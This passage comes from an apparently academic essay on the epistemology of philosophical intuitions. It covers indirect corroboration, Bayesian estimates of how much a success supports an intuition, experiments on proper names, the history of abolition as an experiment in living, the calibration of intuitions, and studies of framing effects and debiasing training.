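If indirect corroboration also counts, logic and mathematics pass. Weinberg then needs a reason to think that philosophical intuitions fail, and Seeger points out that Weinberg never gave one. Seeger thinks these intuitions pass because moral intuitions successfully guide moral and legal practice, intuitions about causation and personal identity help people decide whom to blame, and scientists use distinctions that philosophers drew.

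The dilemma seriously weakens Weinberg's argument as he stated it. Seeger's further claim, that philosophy actually has indirect corroboration, is less secure. Slave codes also guided legal practice for centuries, so the claim depends heavily on what makes guidance successful. Seeger also overlooks a difference between logic and philosophy. Scientists in every field rely on much the same few principles of logic, so each success bears on all of them. Philosophical intuitions are more varied, and the success of one about causation in biology does little to support one about trolleys.

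### How much one success tells us

Bayes' rule can quantify how much a theory's successful application supports the intuition behind it. The calculation starts with the probability that the intuition is true before anyone has applied the theory, say 0.5. A success then multiplies the odds that the intuition is true by the probability of success if it is true, divided by the probability of success if it is false.

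Suppose that applying a theory succeeds with probability 0.8 if the intuition behind it is true and 0.6 if it is false. One success then multiplies the odds that the intuition is true by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which raises its probability from 0.5 to only 0.57. It takes about eleven independent successes to get past 0.95. If the probability of success when the intuition is false were 0.1 instead of 0.6, the factor would be 8, and a single success would raise the intuition's probability from 0.5 to 0.89.

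How much a success supports an intuition depends largely on how likely the success would have been if the intuition were false. The same is true of failures, and when success is likely either way, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. If the chance of success is 0.8 when the intuition is true and 0.6 when it is false, a failure is twice as likely when the intuition is false. One failure then lowers the probability that the intuition is true from 0.5 to 0.33, and it takes more than two successes to offset it.

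Independence also matters. If one country adopts a legal principle because it worked in a similar neighboring country, a second success adds little evidence beyond the first.

### A distinction that biologists use

Seeger's example from science is a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984 and restated in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008). There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause. Sober explained the idea with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs with holes in them. The holes get smaller towards the bottom, so shaking the toy leaves the smallest balls lowest. If the smallest balls also happen to be green, there is selection of green balls, but selection for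 smallness.

The distinction is useful because traits often occur together. One gene may affect several traits (pleiotropy), or two genes may sit near each other on a chromosome and usually be inherited together. A trait can then become common without benefiting the organism, and a biologist who looks for its advantage is wasting time. Seeger counts the distinction's usefulness as a success for philosophical intuition because the distinction rests on an intuitive verdict about a thought experiment.

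The philosopher Jerry Fodor later argued, in effect, that there are no facts about which traits selection is for, because nature has no intentions and no laws settle the matter. Sober replied that selection-for is a causal notion. If Fodor were right, biologists who run experiments to find out which trait natural selection favours would be looking for facts that don't exist, yet they think they have excellent evidence that agricultural pests experienced selection for resistance to DDT. Sober took this as a reason to reject Fodor's premises. External corroboration ought to work this way, with evidence from outside philosophy counting against a philosopher's argument.

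How much the episode supports the original intuition is harder to say. Biologists were already making a similar point without Sober's toy. George Williams observed in 1966 that a flying fish needs to get back into the water, but that nobody should look for an adaptation that brings it down, since gravity is enough. Biologists would probably have gone on distinguishing adaptations from by-products even if Sober had never published, so the success was fairly likely either way.

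The intuition about the toy is also unusually easy to check. Anyone who doubts that the toy sorts by size can drop in a large green ball and see where it stops. Fodor himself conceded that a similar device, which lets through only round marbles, all of them red, sorts for shape because of how its mechanism works. The intuition is a judgment about a cause, and experiments can separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Seeger's best example of indirect corroboration is therefore an intuition that barely needs it, and nobody has a comparable test for the intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

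### What speakers do with names

Theories of reference try to explain what connects a name with the person who bears it. On classical description theories, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke objected with an imaginary case. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it. Description theories then imply that when these people say "Gödel" they are talking about Schmidt. Kripke found this plainly wrong, and many philosophers agreed.

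In 2004 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that students in Hong Kong were less inclined than American students to share Kripke's verdict, which seemed to be another case of an unstable intuition. Genoveva Martí argues in *Reference and Experimental Semantics* that such surveys do not produce data that matter to a theory of reference. The surveys asked people for their intuitions about what a name refers to, and people who use names perfectly well may still be bad at describing how they use them. Researchers can study use directly, as a linguist does when listening to speakers to learn how they form plurals.

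Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, similarly used elicited production, a method in which the experimenter sets up a situation and gets people to talk about it. Description theories predict fairly definitely that people who have heard the story of the theft, and who associate nothing with "Gödel" except the proof, will use the name for the victim and say that somebody robbed Gödel. If they say that Gödel was a thief, they are using the name for the man who did not find the proof. Devitt and Porot concluded that their results count decisively against the classical description theories. Earlier experiments by Machery and two colleagues had suggested that people sometimes use names descriptively and sometimes do not, but Devitt and Porot did not find this variation in seven of their eight tests of usage.

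Such tests have a weakness, which Devitt calls the implicit-scare-quote problem in the abstract of a talk listed by the University of York. Someone who says "Gödel was a thief" may mean only that the man everybody calls Gödel was a thief, just as a sceptic can speak of a "miracle cure" without believing that it cures anybody. The sentence would then be weaker evidence of what the speaker uses the name to refer to. The abstract also mentions evidence from existing texts. James Genone and Tania Lombrozo invented a disease, tyleritis, for an experiment on theories of reference, and many sentences in their own materials used the word in ways that seem inconsistent with description theories.

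Even allowing for scare quotes, this is much stronger support than Sober's distinction got from biology. If the description theories were right, speakers would be unlikely to keep using "Gödel" for a man who didn't fit the description, so this resembles the case where success has a probability of only 0.1 if the intuition is false. It also gives philosophers of language something close to an answer key. They could record their verdicts on a set of cases, compare them with how people talk, and learn how much to trust their verdicts on the next set.

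This works because what a name refers to plausibly depends on how speakers use it. Ethics is different because even a careful study of how people use "wrong" would show only what they call wrong, and in 1700 most English speakers did not call slavery wrong.

### Living by a theory

People can also apply ethical theories, though, by trying to live by them. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) wanted society to allow "different experiments of living", so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". He would let people act on their opinions only at their own risk and in matters that do not primarily concern others. His experiments are therefore better suited to testing ideas about what makes a life go well than ideas about what people owe one another.

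Mill had been the subject of such an experiment himself. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and by his teens he was putting it into practice as a propagandist. At twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats the crisis as evidence against Bentham's view that pleasures differ only in quantity. Mill later held that some pleasures are of a higher kind than others.

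But others have drawn different lessons from the same crisis. The introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, connects it with the common objection that utilitarianism gives people no source of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* attributes it partly to his intense studies and the weight of expectation on him. Mill had started work on the major treatises of philosophy, psychology and government at fifteen, under his father's daily supervision, while also teaching his brothers and sisters. An exhausted twenty-year-old might have broken down regardless of the theory of pleasure he had learnt. Mill kept the principle that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, but changed his account of happiness.

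### Credit and blame

Mill's crisis illustrates a general problem. People apply a theory together with many other assumptions, so when something goes wrong, its defenders can choose which of them to give up. Bach gives an example from the psychology of motivation, psychological hedonism, which holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. It seems to predict that people would enter an "experience machine" if they believed that it would give them ideal pleasure. Most people say they would not. But because the theory doesn't specify exactly what people would do, a hedonist can, as Bach notes, blame weakness of will, some cognitive bias, or the fact that it is painful even to think about the choice.

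The success or failure of an application is weaker evidence about an intuition when the application also rests on other assumptions. Suppose an application rests on four independent assumptions, one of which is a philosopher's intuition, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true. If all four are true, the application is sure to work. If any is false, it has a 50 percent chance of working. A success then raises the probability that the intuition is true from 80 percent to about 86, and a failure lowers it to about 66. If the intuition were the only assumption, a failure would refute it. Real policies and lives rest on far more than four assumptions, so their outcomes are even weaker evidence.

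Scientists have the same difficulty, but they can often get around it by varying one thing at a time. Devitt and Porot, for example, could run eight tests and change the materials. Nobody could repeat Mill's childhood with the same books and less work to see whether he turned out differently.

A false theory can also be useful. Sailors have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns round the earth. Lawyers treat a company as a person who can own property and be sued, and commerce would be much harder if they didn't, but hardly anyone concludes that companies are persons in the sense that matters to the ethics of killing. This is a problem for Seeger's claim that success in court confirms intuitions about personal identity and blame. A legal system needs rules that people can follow and judges can apply, and a simple theory that is roughly right may provide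 them better than a complicated true one. Usefulness is better evidence for a theory when the result would have been hard to get any other way. Even then, it may support only part of the theory. The sphere gives sailors good positions because it gets the directions of the stars right, and their distances make no difference. To use an application as evidence for an intuition, a philosopher has to show that its success depended on the part of the theory that rests on that intuition.

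### The abolition of slavery

Anderson has tried to extend the idea of experiments in living from private happiness to justice, mainly through the history of slavery. She takes much of her approach from the American pragmatist John Dewey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that, for Dewey, a value judgment is roughly the hypothesis "try it, you'll like it", which people test by acting on it. Someone who loves ice cream but finds that it always gives her a stomach ache has reason to revise her opinion of it.

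In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson says that when we consult a moral intuition, we imagine doing something, what would follow, and how we would respond to it. People often regret real decisions that they thought about carefully, so she expects these mental rehearsals to be even worse for situations that nobody takes seriously. Her example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's thought experiment about people who grow from seeds that drift in through the window and take root in the carpet. If human beings reproduced like that, Anderson says, society would be so different that we have no idea what moral rules would make sense.

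Anderson's example of a rehearsal that went wrong is the Marquis de Condorcet's plan for ending slavery, which he condemned in 1781. He thought immediate emancipation would ruin the slaveholders and the economy, so his plan would have kept most people born into slavery at the time enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once, because the existing laws violated their rights. Anderson infers that he was biased. Although his judgment that slavery was wrong has lasted, his judgment about how long its victims could fairly wait looks terrible.

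The governments that abolished slavery also ran something like an experiment. Gabriel (2023), in the *Introduction* to a history of the period, reports that the Colonial Secretary, Edward Stanley, called British emancipation a "mighty experiment" when he proposed it to Parliament in 1833. It freed some 800,000 people, though most of them first had to work for the planters as "apprentices" until 1838. American abolitionists looked mainly at whether the freed people were more productive than they had been as slaves, and whether their morals, education and religion had improved. Their opponents claimed that freedom had ruined the islands where it was tried. The two sides argued about the result for more than thirty years, and such a long delay is itself a problem for testing intuitions this way.

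Better data would not have settled whether emancipation in Jamaica succeeded. Sugar production fell, and according to a page from the University of Miami, half of the island's plantations had folded by 1860. Many of the freed people had left because they were sick of cruel treatment and had found other ways to make a living, though the planters called them lazy. The empty plantations count as a failure if the point of emancipation was to produce sugar more efficiently, but as a success if the point was to let people decide for themselves where to work. An observer has to make a moral judgment about which of these matters more before she can learn anything from the experiment.

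The most serious objection to testing moral intuitions by their results is that the test seems circular. A biologist does not need Sober's intuition to see which moths survive. But someone who says that abolition succeeded, and that its success supports the intuition that slavery is wrong, seems to rely on that intuition to recognise the success. Anderson (2013) raises this problem herself in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*. Most people believe that humanity learnt something when it turned against slavery, and she asks how we can know this without begging the question in favour of what we now think.

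### Can those affected break the circle?

Part of Anderson's answer is to look at what the people who had to live under the rules did and said. Defenders of slavery wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier and better treated than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Slaves also broke tools and left plantations without permission, and some who escaped wrote accounts of their treatment.

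A visitor with no opinion about slavery could have gathered this evidence by counting the people travelling in each direction, so it does not come from the observer's intuition about slavery. It badly damaged the case for slavery because the defenders had based that case on the contentment of the slaves, and people could therefore show that the argument failed without assuming that slavery was wrong.

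The runaways did not by themselves show that slavery was wrong, though. A slaveholder could have abandoned the claim about contentment and said that property rights come first, or that the wishes of black people did not count. The runaways were no evidence against either claim. Getting from "slaves reject slavery" to "slavery is wrong" takes a further premise, that it matters whether people can accept the rules imposed on them. Anderson has such a premise, because she holds that right and wrong consist in the principles that people could agree on together. Others will find the premise very plausible too, but it is a moral claim and presumably rests on intuitions of its own.

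Still, judging an intuition by another one is different from judging it by itself. The premise that people's refusal matters is much more general than any verdict on slavery, and many people accepted it while still being wrong about slavery. Testing one against the other could therefore have come out either way, as a test must. The test is weak only to the extent that both intuitions come from the same bias. Condorcet accepted that slaves had rights, but his prejudice reappeared in his estimate of how long they could wait for them. This is presumably why Anderson wants the affected people to take part in judging the outcome. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom by resisting the terms of their new employment than many white abolitionists would have granted them because of moral arguments alone.

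Unforeseen consequences offer another way out. Few planters had expected to lose so much of their permanent labour after emancipation, and many ended up looking for workers as far away as India and China. An article published by History in Focus describes how freed people in many places were disappointed as well. A person who expects to approve of a result and then recoils from it has learnt something that did not come from her own assumptions. In the 1840s, when West Indian sugar economies faltered and freed people insisted on their rights as workers, some American abolitionists began to describe the success of emancipation in terms other than productivity. The experiment had changed their idea of what to measure. They were still consulting their moral reactions, as a critic could point out, but they were now reacting to something that had happened to real people and that they had not been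 able to imagine beforehand.

Dewey similarly conceded that anyone who judges a result has to hold some values fixed while doing so, but he added that the same person can question those values on another occasion. This does not guarantee that the process leads to the truth. A community might revise its values one at a time for centuries and end up with worse ones, even if each change looked like an improvement by the standards it held at the time.

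People also fail to learn from experience when they cannot recognise its lessons. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious but worked in the slave trade without moral scruples. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Anderson, he looked back on it with horror only later in life, after the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade. He had seen more of the trade's consequences than almost any philosopher, but he needed other people to make him see that they mattered. This is close to Bach's point that nobody can learn from feedback without some way of recognising success.

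Some moral intuitions may never be tested this way. No hospital will let its surgeons kill healthy patients for their organs to test the intuition that this is wrong. This is partly because we can guess what would happen to the hospital, but mostly because we already think it would be murder and trust that judgment enough to forbid the experiment.

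## Can philosophers learn when their intuitions are unreliable?

Even if philosophers cannot tell which of their intuitions are wrong, they might be able to find out how often their intuitions go wrong about some kind of case and trust them accordingly. Weinberg called this ability detectability of margins. People get it with scientific instruments by calibrating them.

### Galileo's telescope

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) argued that intuitions are useless as evidence because philosophers cannot check them the way we can check a telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents asked whether the telescope was producing them. Cummins thought this was a fair question that could be answered simply by pointing the telescope at something whose size, shape and distance were already known, and seeing how it distorted them.

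According to Irikefe, Cummins would require philosophers to test their intuitions on questions with known answers. Those answers must not come from intuition, which the test is meant to check, or from any other source that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts. The test should also leave out questions that everyone is sure to answer alike.

Cummins could think of only one source that would qualify, a fully worked-out theory of the subject, accepted for virtues such as simplicity. But a philosopher with such a theory of knowledge could use it to work out whether Smith knew that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket, without relying on her intuition about the case. So philosophers have no reason to trust their intuitions until they have a theory that makes those intuitions unnecessary.

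Cummins also suspected that intuitions come from theories people hold without noticing, and that these theories are probably inaccurate. That would explain why philosophers can easily dismiss one another's intuitions. A utilitarian can always say that her critic's horror at the surgeon comes from a bad theory he picked up as a child, and the critic has no independent test to cite in reply.

Irikefe answers that eyesight would fail Cummins's test too. An eye doctor asks a patient to read letters from a chart, and knows he has misread one because she can see it herself. If somebody has checked her eyes, that person used eyes too, and the chain ends in eyes nobody had checked. Since doctors test eyesight every day, Irikefe concludes that Cummins set the standard too high. The philosopher Brian Weatherson had pointed out that the senses can check one another, but intuition does not seem to divide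 into kinds that could do the same. Irikefe replies that checking sight against another uncalibrated sense is like checking a platinum thermometer against an uncalibrated mercury one.

Irikefe is right that Cummins's conditions rule out too much, but his thermometer example does less to undermine Weatherson's argument than he thinks. If a mercury thermometer and a platinum one agree hour by hour for a week, that is good evidence that both work, because they have no common source of error. Philosophers have few sources of evidence that are independent in this way. Irikefe also does not mention that if the eye doctor is unsure of the bottom line of the chart, she can walk up to it, and so check a hard use of her eyesight, reading small letters from across the room, against an easy one. Whether philosophers can do anything similar depends on whether we can learn anything about hard intuitions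 from easy ones.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Galileo faced the same difficulty. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's observation that people could check the telescope against towers and other objects on earth, but not against the craters of the moon. Opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this limitation. To trust what the telescope showed of the moon, people had to assume that it worked the same way with light from the sky as with light from a tower.

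Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, call this kind of inference extrapolative calibration. It requires a partial certified basis, which is a part of the subject where we already know the answers. It also requires a theory of the instrument, which explains how the instrument works and gives us reason to expect it to keep working outside that part. Extrapolative calibration escapes Cummins's dilemma because the known answers cover only some of the subject, so we can still use the instrument to learn about the rest.

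Talbot (2009), in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*, had already suggested that psychologists start with intuitions about ordinary matters with known answers, such as how to classify household objects or how other people will behave. Once psychologists know what information these intuitions reflect, what they miss and what distorts them, philosophers can ask whether intuitions with these strengths and weaknesses suit their own questions. Talbot is fairly hopeful about some of those questions, because unconscious thought is better than conscious thought at combining many small details and noticing patterns over long periods, and judgments about responsibility or causation probably depend on such details.

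Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues were less hopeful, because they thought every candidate for a starting point lacked one of the two ingredients. We can be confident of ordinary and easy intuitions, but we have no theory, even a rough one, on which people who are right about these will also be right about most of the cases philosophers discuss. Forceful intuitions, expert intuitions and those that follow careful reflection have the opposite problem. If reflection makes intuitions reliable, it should do so in philosophy too, but nobody has established that reflective intuitions are correct. They concluded that philosophers had no good way of calibrating intuitions yet, but might find one.

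Irikefe thinks that the missing theory exists. It is the view, defended in different forms by Timothy Williamson and Jennifer Nagel, that people judge philosophical cases with the same abilities they use in daily life. Nagel compares seeing that someone in a story has knowledge with recognising a friend's face. An ordinary chess player can make sense of a new position because the pieces still move the same way. Irikefe thinks that readers can cope with unfamiliar cases for the same reason, as long as the case describes something that could easily happen in the actual world. He calls such cases mundane, though they need not be common or likely. Winning a national lottery is very unlikely, but it could easily happen, because only a few balls would have to fall differently.

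Irikefe's main example is a version of Gettier's case. Paul Jones rings a hospital, learns that it has a patient called Mary Jones, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. She is, because she had a heart attack on the way home, but the patient he heard about is a different Mary Jones. Machery and his colleagues put this story to people in 23 countries and 17 languages, and between roughly 70 and 90 percent gave answers that fit Gettier's verdict. Irikefe accepts that experiments have the last word, and that a mundane case may still produce unstable answers.

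This is a reasonable answer to half of the problem. We would expect such wide agreement if people were using a shared everyday ability. But the same ability can work less well in new surroundings. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) mentions that weather forecasters give very accurate probabilities of rain but are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions, though they presumably use the same mind for both.

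The other half of the problem is the starting point, which is stronger in epistemology than in ethics. If I tell you that a porter knows when the train leaves, and you rely on him and miss it, you have some evidence that I was wrong. Irikefe also counts everyday judgments that an act is kind or cruel as part of the certified basis. I can find out that an act hurt somebody when I thought it had not, but that doesn't settle whether hurting him was wrong. People's agreement about whether it was wrong is weak support, as the long acceptance of slavery shows.

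### Having something at stake

The ordinary language philosopher Avner Baz denies that the everyday use of a word and a philosopher's use of it are similar enough for any of this to work. In daily life, when a speaker says that somebody knows something, others act on it and may complain afterwards, and Baz thinks that this keeps speakers competent. But a person who gives the wrong answer about a Gettier story risks only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus".

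Irikefe replies that having something at stake often makes people worse judges. In one survey, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen percent of Donald Trump's voters chose the half-empty photograph of his inauguration, compared with 3 percent of non-voters. This is a good reason not to treat consequences as a guarantee of competence, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Most of Trump's voters answered correctly, and the rest could have checked their answer by counting the people in the photographs.

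He also cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues to show that answers about imaginary cases are connected with everyday moral judgment. People who endorsed sacrificing one person to save several in cases like the footbridge also tended to be more lenient about real-world misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account. The correlation was 0.25, so differences in one measure account for about 6 percent of the differences in the other. This does not help with calibration, because it does not show whether the people who endorsed the sacrifice judged the footbridge case correctly.

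### Strange cases

Machery argued in 2017 that intuitions tend to be unreliable about the kinds of cases philosophers use. These cases describe situations that people rarely or never meet, and they separate features that normally go together, so the shortcuts that serve us well in daily life may mislead us. For example, pushing someone off a bridge normally kills him and saves nobody. When a philosopher stipulates that the push will certainly save five people, readers may still react as they would to the normal case.

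Irikefe accepts part of this. He would give up cases in which lightning creates a perfect copy of a man out of swamp matter, or a person splits into two, because they could happen only if biology or physics were different. He keeps the hospital case, although it also separates features that usually go together (being told the truth about one's wife, and being told about one's wife). The footbridge case seems to fall in between. It breaks no law of nature, but it is hard to believe anyone could be sure that one man's body would stop a trolley.

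Infinite quantities are a clearer example of where intuitions fail, and one of the few that Talbot says philosophers have identified. By the standard mathematical measure, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because every whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6) with nothing left over on either list. Yet it seems obvious that there are only half as many even numbers. Mathematicians discovered the mistake by proof, which does not depend on intuition. A moral philosopher comparing two imaginary worlds, each with infinitely many happy people, can learn from the mathematicians' direct feedback that her sense of "more" is unreliable here, even though she has no proof about which world is better.

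### Wording and order

Most of what researchers know about unstable moral judgments concerns framing and order effects. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that everyone would under the second. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

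This looks alarming for the method of cases, but Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that effects on moral judgments are usually smaller. She left out the disease problem and similar studies because they ask what people would choose, not what is right. For the rest, she calculated the difference between the percentages of people who made a judgment under each framing. In one study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, Nick lies about a defect to sell a car. Among participants who first read a version with a stranger as the buyer, 88 percent rated lying to a friend as worse. Among those who read the version with a friend first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order decided the judgment for 22 percent of people, and that 78 percent would have said the same either way.

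Across the studies that found an effect, the share of people who would have given the same answer averaged about 80 percent and ranged from 60 to 96 percent. Most of the lowest figures came from a single study with only twenty-five people in each group. She suggests that 80 percent is enough for an intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it. She also expects people's answers to be more stable on everyday matters they have firm opinions about.

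This calculation is too generous, however, because subtracting the percentages gives only the smallest share of people who could have changed their answer. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so figures of 88 and 66 percent are compatible with anywhere from 22 to 46 percent changing their answer. Only an experiment that gives both versions to the same people can show how many do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) ran one on four kinds of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger.

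McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, make a similar criticism of Demaree-Cotton and collected far more data, from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. They looked only at wordings that stressed either the good or the bad side of the same outcome, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average difference between groups was half a standard deviation, but it fell to 0.22 of a standard deviation when they corrected for the fact that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who read one wording would then give a higher answer than a random person who read the other about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording had no effect.

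The two reviews hardly overlap, which explains part of the disagreement. Demaree-Cotton mostly counted order effects, while McDonald and colleagues counted only wording effects, about 85 percent of them from the disease problem or variations on it. There is also a dispute about whether the wordings are equivalent. Someone who reads that 200 people "will be saved" may think that others could survive too, in which case it is reasonable to answer differently. So philosophers can safely conclude that wording makes a modest difference to the average lay person's judgment about cases like the disease problem. The size of the difference in other cases, or for any one person, is much less certain.

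Several framings may also affect a judgment at once. Suppose that a judgment has a 20 percent chance of depending on each of three irrelevant features: the order of the cases, the wording, and some third feature. If the three are independent, the chance that the judgment depends on none of them is only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and says that nobody had yet studied how such effects combine.

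### Stable but wrong, stable but weaker

People's judgments about the footbridge case were fairly stable in these experiments. In one study that Demaree-Cotton lists, 46 percent of people found it acceptable to push the man when they read the case in one position, and 48 percent when they read it in another. That difference was not significant, whereas order did change how many people approved of turning the trolley onto a side track. But if there is a correct answer about the footbridge, about half of the participants got it wrong in either order. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, notes that Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80 percent measures consistency, and that people can be consistently mistaken.

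In the main argument, Andow grants that framing seldom turns a yes into a no, but argues that it may still change how strongly people feel. Philosophers rely on the strength of their intuitions whenever two conflict. For example, John and Jane both have the intuitions that it is wrong to claim benefits one has no legal right to and that the state should help disabled people. John feels the first strongly and the second weakly, and Jane the reverse. Although they agree on both points, they will probably design quite different welfare systems.

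In an experiment that gave people several trolley cases in different orders, the average answers about opening a trapdoor were 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in another, on a scale from 1 to 6. Both are below the midpoint of 3.5, but 3.24 is nearly neutral and 2.12 is fairly definite. Andow imagines a student whose class on climate change comes straight after one on reproductive ethics every week for a term. The order makes the claims of future generations seem a little stronger or weaker to her than they otherwise would. She finds certain objections persuasive, writes her essay on them, and goes on to study the topic as a graduate student. The order of her classes has then influenced her career, even though its direct effect on her intuitions might have worn off by the next morning.

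Andow's example is invented, and nobody has traced a philosopher's opinions to a timetable, but it shows why philosophers would find this sort of influence hard to notice. The student would remember her reasons, which may have been good, but nothing would prompt her to recall the previous class.

Some intuitions may be more reliable than others. A person who thinks that one should push the man can still agree that his death counts against doing so, and several writers have suggested that intuitions about what counts might resist framing, unlike intuitions about what one should do all things considered. Andow (2018) tested this in a series of experiments in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*. Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that framing did not affect these intuitions, although many participants rejected claims that some philosophers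 regard as self-evident. A philosopher could reasonably respond by relying more on judgments about which features matter and less on overall verdicts. Einhorn's doctors were also better at judging features than at reaching overall verdicts.

### Errors without a pattern

Errors of eyesight mostly occur under known conditions, such as extreme tiredness, so we can trust our eyes the rest of the time. Talbot worries that mistaken intuitions occur throughout philosophy and, as far as anyone knows, are not confined to particular topics or circumstances. In 2009, he knew of no attempt to describe them systematically.

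Experimenters have since identified some of the conditions that make intuitions unreliable. The order of cases seems to affect judgments about turning the trolley but not about the footbridge, and perhaps only when the preceding cases are similar. But experimenters find errors by looking for inconsistency, so they miss any error that everybody makes in every wording. Their findings also change as new studies come out. Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, though he has no idea why he has them. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg reported that whether people credit him with knowledge depends on which case they read before. According to Irikefe, three experiments published in 2021 found no such effect, and three more in 2023 could not reproduce it consistently. A philosopher who stopped using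 Truetemp in 2009 because of the original study would have discarded evidence for a bad reason.

Irikefe optimistically concludes from this that intuitions about some notorious cases are more stable than they seemed. It also shows that information about when intuitions fail can be wrong and takes years to settle.

### Discounting intuitions and improving them

Suppose, though, that a philosopher does learn where her intuitions are weak. Of her 100 judgments about cases, 60 concern ordinary situations and 40 concern outlandish ones. She is right about 90 percent of the ordinary cases and 55 percent of the outlandish ones, so 76 of her judgments are correct. If she drops the outlandish cases, 90 percent of the judgments she still relies on are correct, but none of her intuitions has improved, and she has no evidence left on 40 questions.

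How much she gains depends on whether she can pick out the bad judgments, which is where Talbot's worry bites:

| What she does | Judgments kept | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| Drops the 40 outlandish cases | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Drops 40 cases, of which only 20 are outlandish | 60 | 47 | 78% |
| Drops 40 cases at random | 60 | about 46 | 76% |

If her errors follow no pattern she can recognise, discounting does nothing except cost her evidence.

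If practice instead improved her intuitions, raising her accuracy on the outlandish cases from 55 to 65 percent, she would still answer all 100 questions and get about 80 right. The expertise defence claims that philosophical training brings this kind of improvement. Discounting is more modest, but it may be enough to make the method of cases more trustworthy, because a philosopher, unlike a judge, can decline to decide a case such as Mr Truetemp's.

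Setting aside intuitions about strange cases would hinder some debates more than others. Rival theories tend to agree about ordinary cases, which is partly why philosophers invented the strange ones. Anyone who wants to know whether a person consists in a body or in a set of memories will learn little from people whose bodies and memories stay together. Sometimes a philosopher can get better evidence on the same question by replacing a strange case with a more ordinary one. Alvin Plantinga tried to show that forming beliefs reliably is not enough for knowledge by imagining a man whose brain lesion, caused by cosmic rays, makes him believe correctly that he has a brain lesion. Linda Zagzebski thought that such abnormal cases carried much less weight, and suggested instead using Oblonsky in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, who forms beliefs in a reliable but defective way.

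She also need not discard the weak judgments entirely. If forty independent judgments, each 55 percent likely to be right, all bore on one theory, there would be about a 68 percent chance that most of them were right. But her judgments would not be independent, since they come from one person with one set of habits, so it would be rash to count them as if they were.

### Does knowing about a bias reduce it?

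Psychologists have found a "bias blind spot": people tend to see themselves as less biased than their peers. So a philosopher who reads about order effects or framing in the hope of becoming less prone to them may believe the findings but think they apply mainly to other people.

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether brief training could do better. One experiment targeted the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking for and interpreting evidence in a way that supports what one already thinks) and the habit of explaining behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it. Another targeted three more biases, including the tendency to stick too closely to the first number one hears. Participants either watched a video of about half an hour or played a computer game for about an hour. Both explained each bias, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative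 explanations. The game also put players in situations that provoked the biases, and after each level it told them how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice.

The researchers measured bias before the training, immediately after it, and again two or three months later. The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately after the training and by at least 24 percent at the follow-up. The videos reduced it by about 19 percent or more both times. The improvement extended to kinds of problem that the training had not covered.

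The training also seems to have affected decisions that people did not know were a test. Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave a game of this kind to 290 graduate students, some of whom happened to play it before working on a business case in one of their courses and some after. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who had already played the game were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution, which merely confirmed their initial hypothesis.

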